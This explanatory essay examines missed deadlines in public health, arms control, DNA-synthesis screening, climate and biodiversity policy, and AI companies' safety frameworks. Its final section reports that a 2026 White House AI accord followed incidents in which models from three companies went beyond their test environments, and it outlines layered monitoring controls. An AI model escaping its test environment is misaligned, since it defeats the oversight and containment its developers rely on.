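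The 2027 date can no longer be met. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 wild polio cases in 2026 by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan officials blamed the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan has done better, with ten cases by late November (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026), compared with 31 the year before. Together the two countries have already matched the 2025 world total of 52 cases (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026).

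The global effort to eradicate polio has missed every target date, yet cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988. Two of the three types of wild virus are gone, and the third survives naturally in only two countries. Routine vaccination was already spreading in the 1980s and would have prevented many cases even without a target. It probably would not have cleared the virus from India, which recorded its last wild case in 2011 after repeated vaccination campaigns aimed at every young child. The dates helped raise money for those campaigns. Donors have since become less generous, and in 2025 the effort's partners planned to cut their budget for the following year by 40%.

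### The smallpox virus in two freezers

After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to Atlanta or Moscow. The Moscow collection later moved to Siberia. A WHO committee recommended destroying both collections by the end of 1993. WHO's members or advisers then moved the date to June 1995, June 1999 and the end of 2002. In 2002 the members allowed research to continue without a fixed end date, and they have discussed destroying the collections several times since without setting a new date.

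A technician with a steam steriliser could have destroyed either country's stock in a day, but the United States and Russia preferred to keep the virus. Their scientists argued that they needed it to develop drugs and better vaccines, and this research led to the first approved smallpox drug, in 2018. Opponents replied that any remaining stock could leak. The members made the date conditional on essential research finishing first, but the people doing the research had the most say over when it was finished.

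Delay has also made the original target less valuable. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room. Four years later Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. Destroying the two collections would no longer ensure that the virus was gone.

### Nine months to destroy germ weapons

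The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975 and gave its members nine months to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it had no inspectors, and its only remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On paper, every member met the date. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks before the treaty took effect, so it had to do nothing new to meet the deadline. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official text, was expanding its programme at the time. A supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, did much of the work, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

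In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992, more than sixteen years after the destruction date. The United States believes that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

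Inspecting for biological weapons would have been harder than inspecting for missiles. A laboratory can regrow a stock of bacteria from a single vial, and the same tanks can produce vaccines, so a count of destroyed weapons is weaker evidence of disarmament. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not.

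### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. In 2002 American researchers built a working poliovirus from manufactured DNA, and biosecurity specialists began asking sellers to check orders and customers' identities. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that a US advisory board recommended in 2006 that federally funded buyers use only sellers that made these checks. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010. It promised to review the guidance regularly but set no date for doing so, and published the revised version 13 years later.

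President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added deadlines to the process, partly because officials feared that AI would make DNA easier to misuse.

| Due | What was due | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2024 | A White House screening framework | Published on 29 April | Met late, by two days |
| 26 April 2025 | Federally funded researchers buy only from sellers that declare they screen | President Trump ordered a replacement nine days later | Overtaken |
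| August 2025 | The replacement | Issued on 5 November 2026 | Met late, by 15 months |
| November 2025 | A strategy for research without federal money | Nothing published by June 2026 | Missed |
| 13 October 2026 | Stricter screening, including of shorter sequences | The new policy has its own schedule | Replaced with October 2027 |

The 2023 order had also directed two agencies to develop technical standards and ways to test sellers' screening. Neither agency had produced them when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. So even if the April 2025 rule had lasted, buyers would have had to rely on sellers' own declarations.

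The evidence on voluntary screening was not encouraging. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA fragments that someone could have used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. An industry group called the test misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were linked to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Sources disagree about which rule applied while the government wrote the replacement. Epstein and colleagues treat the 2024 framework as rescinded, whereas *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as in force until its successor arrived. Researchers who had to comply were also confused. Some thought the 2023 voluntary guidance still applied, and others thought nothing did.

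Trump's order allowed 90 days for the replacement. It took 549, about as long as agencies usually take to finish a proposed rule. The order set no penalty for lateness, and the delay mostly left sellers and laboratories waiting. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists 18 federal actions on the subject since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most were reports, letters and bills, and only the 2024 framework specified where laboratories could buy.

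The new policy has much stronger enforcement than the old one. Sellers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through a screening service that the standards agency NIST has verified. Laboratories that buy elsewhere can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for it for up to five years, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

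It is less certain that NIST can do the work in time. It has to write the standards, verify the screening services and test the sellers before the policy takes full effect, and it depends on funding for this work that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the Stanford biologist Drew Endy praised the move to verified screening but questioned the money and the short timetable. The October 2027 date therefore has the same weakness as the 2012 date in the health regulations, though this time the government that set the date could also fund the work.

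The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. By one estimate, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, so many sellers may decide to screen everybody, though nothing requires them to. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market, and the EU is considering a similar law, which Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt in 2027.

### The Pandemic Agreement

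In December 2021, with COVID still spreading, WHO's members began negotiating a treaty on preparing for the next pandemic and set a deadline of May 2024. They missed the deadline and extended it by up to a year. On 1 June 2024, the last day of their annual assembly, they did adopt amendments to the health regulations, an existing treaty, but they left the disputes with the most money at stake for the new treaty.

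The hardest of those disputes concerned the exchange of virus samples for vaccines. Poorer countries were willing to share samples and genetic data quickly if they were assured a share of the resulting products, but governments with large drug industries were wary of binding their companies to such terms. The members met the second date by moving the details of this exchange into an annex due a year later, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

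The annex was not ready in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged heads of government to help finish it, recalling a pandemic that had killed up to 20 million people. Talks in September ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. That month, one of the agreement's original negotiators cautioned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

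Both views are reasonable. A rushed annex that drug companies or virus-sharing countries refused to join would be of little use, and the extra year in 2024 did lead to an agreement. But the memory of COVID, which led governments to negotiate, fades with each extension. Missing the date also delays the whole Pandemic Agreement, because countries can't sign it until the members adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. In November 2026, member states recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they succeed, they will have completed the text three years after the original date, and countries will still have to ratify it.

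## Whether missed dates breed cynicism

Critics of dated targets say that repeatedly extending a deadline, as WHO's members have done with the Pandemic Agreement, teaches companies and states to wait for the next extension. There is fairly good evidence that some organisations learn to wait. Critics also say that missed targets make the public lose trust or give up, but the evidence for that is much more mixed. They also say that a missed target achieves nothing, though some missed targets have coincided with large gains.

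### Learning to wait

Suppose a firm is 80% confident that its regulator is strict. It believes that a strict regulator extends a deadline 20% of the time, because real difficulties come up, and a lax one 90% of the time. The regulator then grants an extension. Out of 100 such regulators, the 80 strict ones would grant 16 extensions and the 20 lax ones would grant 18. Strict regulators account for 16 of the 34 extensions, so the firm's confidence that its regulator is strict falls to about 47%. A second extension lowers it to about 16%.

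| Extensions so far | Confidence that the regulator is strict | Chance that it enforces the next date | Expected penalty if the fine is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 66% | $660,000 |
| One | 47% | 43% | $430,000 |
| Two | 16% | 22% | $220,000 |

If acting on time costs the firm $500,000 more than acting late, it will prepare for the original date but stop after a single extension. After two extensions, enforcing one deadline would raise the firm's confidence in the regulator from 16% to about 61%, because a lax regulator rarely enforces anything. But enforcement may be impractical if the whole industry has waited, as American carmakers had by 1977.

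American doctors and hospitals behaved much like this firm when the government ordered them to adopt ICD-10, a new set of codes for recording diagnoses. The government first set the switch for October 2013, then moved it to October 2014. Six months before that date, Congress postponed it by at least another year. In a survey later in 2014 by WEDI, a health-industry group, about two-thirds of the providers who answered said they had slowed their preparations or put them on hold. Respondents also named uncertainty about further delays as an obstacle. The switch went ahead in 2015, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, rejected claims at about its usual rate in the first weeks.

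The REAL ID Act of 2005 took longer to enforce. It set standards for state driving licences, and from May 2008 airport security was supposed to refuse licences that fell short. The government postponed the date repeatedly, and airports began enforcing it only in May 2025. In early 2024, little more than half of the licences and identity cards in circulation met the standard. Crowds at licensing offices just before the final date suggest that many people had been waiting to see whether the government would enforce the deadline. The states had other reasons for delay, since many of them objected to the law's cost and its effect on privacy.

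Officials also extend deadlines because people aren't ready, so repeated extensions alongside slow preparation don't show which caused the other. The ICD-10 survey is better evidence because it asked providers what they did after the extension. The EU has postponed some of its AI rules, so companies subject to them can now make the same calculation.

### The dispute over "twelve years"

Public reaction to deadlines became a subject of dispute after October 2018, when the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Newspapers and campaigners took this to mean that twelve years were left to save the climate, though twelve was the low end of a likely range of 12 to 34. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) traced how a temperature limit had been converted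 into a budget of permissible emissions, and then into the time left before that budget ran out.

Asayama and colleagues argued that a climate deadline implies sudden catastrophe once it passes, whereas most climate damage is likely to be gradual or intermittent. When no catastrophe arrives on the date, people may conclude that scientists cried wolf. Politicians may also look for ways to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. They could let temperatures pass the limit for a while and promise to bring them down later, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would hold down temperatures without cutting emissions. Unless a great deal of carbon dioxide were then removed from the air, the deadline would be extended indefinitely. The article offered no data on whether any of this happens.

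Hulme (2019), one of its five authors, also argued in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* that people can worry about only so many things, so a countdown leads them to neglect concerns without one. *Climate Emergency Hazard*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, accepted that these risks were serious but argued that they were worth facing, because climate change is urgent and the world was unlikely to focus only on it for long. The climate blog HotWhopper (2019) replied more bluntly that meeting several deadlines is simply planning.

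In 2017 Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UN climate office, and other prominent figures published a list in *Nature* of climate targets the world needed to meet by 2020. In Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), Jesse Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets.

| Goal for 2020 | Target | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share of electricity | 30% | 26.4% (2019) |
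| Electric share of new car sales | 15% | 2.6% (2019) |
| Climate finance per year | $1 trillion | $546 billion (2018) |
| Green bonds issued per year | More than $810 billion | About $255 billion (2019) |

Reynolds argued that such misses make supporters despondent and give opponents an argument to use against them. His figures show that the dates were missed, but they don't show that anyone lost heart. Two of the targets were reached in 2023, when renewables passed 30% of the world's electricity and electric cars passed 15% of new car sales, so giving up on them in 2020 would have been premature.

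The experiments mostly contradict the critics. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to read a news article with a climate deadline, an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, or nothing. *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, from the University of Central Florida, reports that people who read the deadline article saw climate change as more severe, felt more able to do something about it, and supported political action more than people who read nothing. Readers of the refutation did not show greater support for political action. Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign of despair or disengagement.

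King's Business School's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports Ozlem Tetik and David Faro's finding that a threat felt more urgent when described by the time left, such as "within 20 years", than by a calendar year. London Business School reports that articles giving the time left had a 25% higher engagement rate, and that people were more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when the threat was described this way.

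These experiments tested deadlines that had not yet passed. A person who finds "twelve years" motivating in 2019 might feel differently in 2031. Hulme told the environmental news site Grist that passing 1.5°C could leave some people cynical and disillusioned. Researchers may soon be able to check whether it does. Scientists now speak of temperatures overshooting the limit, according to *The hard road back from overshoot* (2026), a feature in *Nature Climate Change*.

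### Tornadoes that never came

Weather warnings have a much longer record of being wrong. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. Neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings, and their impressions of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

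Other researchers disagree. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied deaths instead of survey answers and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical gap between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Deaths are harder to misreport than survey answers, but areas with more false alarms may differ in some other way that makes their tornadoes deadlier. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, also found that false alarms reduced trust in the weather service and people's willingness to act on later warnings.

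Results outside tornado research are just as divided. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* studied 419 people who had been under a heavy-rain warning in 2023. Those who believed false alarms were common were about as likely to protect themselves as the others, although a sample of that size could miss a modest effect. But in an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, people who had experienced a forecast system prone to false alarms spent less on protection when the next warning came.

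The disagreement may come partly from how much people know about past false alarms. Participants in an experiment see each false alarm soon after the warning, whereas the residents in Lim's surveys knew little about their county's record. If so, missed dates should do more harm among people who follow them closely, such as a carmaker's lawyers, than among most voters, who don't know how often a regulator has given way.

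Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to dated targets because forecasters do not control the storm, while a government that misses its own target may have had the power to meet it. People may forgive a wrong forecast more readily than a broken promise. Sheltering for half an hour is also much easier than rebuilding a factory, so a household can reasonably heed a doubtful warning.

### Missed, with gains

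The claim that a missed target achieves nothing is easier to check against the Millennium Development Goals, eight goals that followed a declaration by 189 countries in 2000 and had targets due in 2015. One target was to cut the death rate of young children by two-thirds from its 1990 level. The rate fell by a little over half, so the world missed the target.

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, examined whether progress sped up after 2000. They counted the countries that improved faster than before, tested whether average rates of progress had changed, and estimated how many lives the faster progress had saved. For child deaths they used two baselines, which extended each country's trends from 1990 to 2000 and from 1996 to 2001. Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* gives their updated results.

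| Cause of death | Extra lives saved by faster progress (millions) |
|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 9.7 to 18.7 |
| HIV/AIDS | 7.7 |
| Tuberculosis | About 3.2 |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Total | 20.9 to 30.3 |

Meeting the child-mortality target would have saved another 8.8 million lives. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than if the earlier trend had continued. Progress on hunger, water and sanitation was mixed, and there was no systematic sign of faster progress on the environment.

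McArthur and Rasmussen caution that it is difficult to tell whether the goals caused the acceleration, because so much else was happening. In the same few years, donors set up large funds for vaccines and for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and the price of HIV drugs collapsed. The goals may have helped to raise the money, but the donors had other motives. The goals for water, sanitation and the environment had the same date and signatories but did not bring the same gains, so the date alone was not enough.

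Judging by hit rate would also reward the wrong countries here. Poor countries and those in sub-Saharan Africa accounted for much of the acceleration, while middle-income countries typically made larger total gains but sped up less. Before the deadline, Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart argued in *How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged* (2013) that countries should be judged by the pace of their progress, not by whether they reached the targets.

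The biodiversity targets have a worse record.

| Agreed | Due | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2010 | Slow the loss of biodiversity significantly, with 21 supporting targets | Missed, with none of the 21 fully met worldwide |
| 2010 | 2020 | 20 | None fully met, six partly |
| 2022 | 2030 | 23 | Off track on 22 by 2026 |

Protected areas at sea still more than doubled in the decade before the 2020 deadline, though they covered under 8% of the ocean against a target of 10%, and many allow fishing. The count of 22 targets falling short in the current round comes from Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026), which covered a draft UN report.

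The biodiversity treaty's two earlier failures did not drive governments away. Nearly 90% of its 196 parties have set national targets in the current round, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). However, fewer than half of the national targets that governments have assessed are on track, and governments tend to leave out the difficult parts. Many promised to pay for good practices, but far fewer promised to cut subsidies that damage nature. If the earlier misses bred cynicism, it may take the form of governments continuing to take part but promising less than the treaty calls for.

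The Sustainable Development Goals, which replaced the Millennium Development Goals in 2015, are due in 2030. Of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% are worse than in 2015, according to the United Nations release *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026). Governments will probably meet fewer than 36% of these targets, since moderate progress may not be enough. The release also lists large gains, such as safely managed drinking water for nearly a billion more people. But it compares the present with 2015 rather than with the earlier trend, so it can't show how much the goals contributed.

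### Explained delays and silence

An explanation may limit the damage from a missed date, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from hazard warnings. People keep responding to these warnings after false alarms as long as they understand the basis for the warning, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026). The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) also advises that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open, but notes that frequent false alarms weaken the response over time. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trusted and followed bad-weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. A government could likewise publish its estimate of the chance of meeting a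 target.

The example of the firm and its regulator suggests why explanations could work. An extension greatly lowered the firm's confidence that the regulator was strict because the firm thought a strict regulator would rarely grant one. Suppose instead that a fire has destroyed the only factory making a part that everyone needs. A strict regulator might then extend the date 85% of the time and a lax one 95%, so an extension would lower the firm's confidence only from 80% to 78%. The firm has to be able to check the reason, however, because a lax regulator can invent one.

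A new date helps if somebody checks progress towards it. The countries that were late in destroying their chemical weapons and the donors that were late with climate finance both published new dates and eventually finished, though money and inspectors may have helped more than being open about the delay. The partners in the polio eradication campaign have also kept announcing new dates, but they have not finished. In Yerevan in October 2026, governments responded to the poor review of the biodiversity targets with a list of priorities and announcements of nearly $2 billion in funding, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). They kept the 2030 date. Eco-Business' *COP17* criticised the summit for producing few concrete steps.

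Silence about a missed target may damage public trust less than admitting the miss, at least at first, because people can't become cynical about a target they have forgotten. But those who set the target learn that they can miss it without consequences, as the companies that stopped reporting on their 2020 emissions targets probably learned.

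## AI companies' dated safety promises

AI companies have mostly written their own safety promises, as firms do with emissions targets, and usually face nothing worse than criticism for breaking them. Watchdogs have followed the AI promises more closely than emissions targets, so it is easier to establish who delivered what and when.

### Eight commitments without dates

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to let outsiders test their models for dangers, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. The companies set no deadlines but said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

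In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the grades measure openness as well as conduct.

When a promise has no date, people can keep arguing about whether a company is late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise to report on its models. Google said it had kept its commitments. Nobody could settle the dispute because Google and the other companies had promised to publish such reports without saying how soon after a release.

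### Sixteen frameworks due in Paris

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would handle severe risks from its most advanced models. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the commitments would "ensure" that the companies were transparent and accountable, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them, and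 a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked companies for frameworks "unless they have already done so". Three of the 16 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already published theirs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was the first framework of this kind. Google published its framework four days before signing.

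| First framework | Companies among the original 16 |
|---|---|
| Before the promise | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| June 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| A partial substitute | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The last two rows come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that tests AI models. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, the leading French developer, missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris.

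Ten of the 16 companies, or 63%, had therefore published something by the summit or around it, if xAI's draft counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded the companies nine days after the deadline, was stricter and found that ten had not fully kept the promise, which leaves six successes, or 38%. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it failed six companies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, divides the ten that had not fully kept the promise into four that partly complied and six that fell short.

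Four more companies later signed: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, which makes 12 out of 20.

The date probably affected when companies published. Of the seven that wrote a first framework after signing, six released it in the month it was due. Some would no doubt have written one anyway, since regulators were beginning to ask for similar documents. The date seems to have had no effect once it had passed, as none of the six companies that missed it had published a full framework ten months later.

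### What the frameworks left out

A company could publish on time and still omit much of what it had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviewed the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine defined capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for a response. Nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. All three elements are in the Seoul text, but only six frameworks had them all: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

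These aren't the same six companies that satisfied The Midas Project, which named Meta among the failures. METR checked whether each element was present, while The Midas Project also objected to thresholds that were vague or left out some risks. A promise to define "intolerable" risk leaves room for such disagreements.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Many of the commitments were also too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company was keeping them.

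Some frameworks allow a company's safeguards to depend on what its rivals do, an exception that the Seoul text does not mention. Google's February 2025 version, already in place when the Paris summit opened, warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

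xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also set a second date for itself. Its draft of February 2025 covered only future models that it had not yet begun to develop, and it promised a revised version within three months. The final framework appeared in August, a little over three months late. The Midas Project pointed out the missed date in May, and it got some press coverage, which is more than most companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets received.

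Finishing the framework did not improve xAI's standing for long. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the company fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic had the highest grade, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied largely on public material, and four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Still, the index comes closer to measuring what the Seoul summit wanted than a count of published documents does.

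### OpenAI's two deadlines

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. It created a team for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

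The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never supplied the 20%.

The four-year deadline, July 2027, has not yet passed, but OpenAI in effect dropped the target when it dissolved the team. As with the promise to conquer cancer by 1976, nobody had defined what would count as solving the problem. Unlike the cancer resolution, OpenAI's goal came with a specific promise of resources. But outsiders could not check whether the team had received the computing power, and its leaders spoke publicly about the shortage only when they left.

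OpenAI did much better with its next deadline. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that it might "totally fail". In September 2026 OpenAI said in a post, *Research acceleration*, that it had met the first goal.

The obvious difference is financial. A company that builds an AI researcher can use it to improve its products and get ahead of its rivals, so the cost of acting on time, c, may be negative. OpenAI did not need a penalty to keep working on the intern. A company that spends the same computing power on alignment research gains less, and much of the benefit goes to the public.

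The target date for the intern was also only eleven months away when Altman announced it, and AI systems were already improving quickly at research tasks. He could choose a date by extending that trend, as NASA's engineers partly could in 1961. Alignment had no comparable trend, so its four-year target was closer to a guess.

A third, less flattering reason is that OpenAI chose the word "intern" and decided for itself when a system deserved it. OpenAI later estimated that, of the research tasks its agents were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a system that fails at about half of such tasks qualifies as an intern,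 but the improvement since March is large.

Companies don't always meet their target dates for AI capabilities, however. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small paid service in one city in June 2025. It had a strong commercial reason to meet the date, so the profit motive is not enough when a target is far beyond what engineers can do. Two OpenAI goals and one from Tesla are too few to establish a general rule.

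### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed its first missed deadline, having finished the latest round of tests three days late. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible and resembles the worry about hurried drug reviews. But the change also shows how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

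A much bigger change came on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and replaced part of it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for the following months and years. Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old rule had also given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached the next level, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

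The promise to pause always had exceptions. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people took the promise as binding anyway, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are "no hard commitments". The company says it will report publicly on whether it meets them and that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

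| Goal | Status in Anthropic's policy log |
|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" research projects on security | Met by 2 April 2026, then replaced with more detailed goals for the projects |
| Complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | Met by 2 April 2026 |
| Develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than its hundreds of outside testers | No result reported by 26 May 2026 |
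| Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats | No result reported by 26 May 2026 |
| Publish a "policy roadmap" for governments | No result reported by 26 May 2026 |

Anthropic met the first two goals within six weeks of publishing the roadmap, and both were of the easiest kind. It could launch a project or finish an internal report whenever it chose, whether or not the research succeeded, and outsiders have to take its word about the report. The goals for finding flaws and searching records will be a better test, because Anthropic can meet them only if the research succeeds.

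Anthropic has also kept revising the policy that includes the roadmap. It issued three updates between April and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version, 3.4. In one of the changes, Anthropic said it remained free to pause if it thought a pause appropriate, as any company is.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some that it uses only internally. But it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, and an independent reviewer is involved only under narrow conditions. Williams and Freund also feared that other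 companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

Other critics thought the loss was greater. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without a clear line that triggers a response, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A pause would also have been a visible sacrifice that showed a company took the risk seriously, while a report in which the company admitted high risk would attract much less attention.

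Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power suggests that this would help only if someone outside the company could check the figures.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's current term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement followed incidents in which models from three of the signatories had gone beyond their test environments.

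The accord calls on companies to have four layers of control: monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses it, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". The accord had no dates or penalties.

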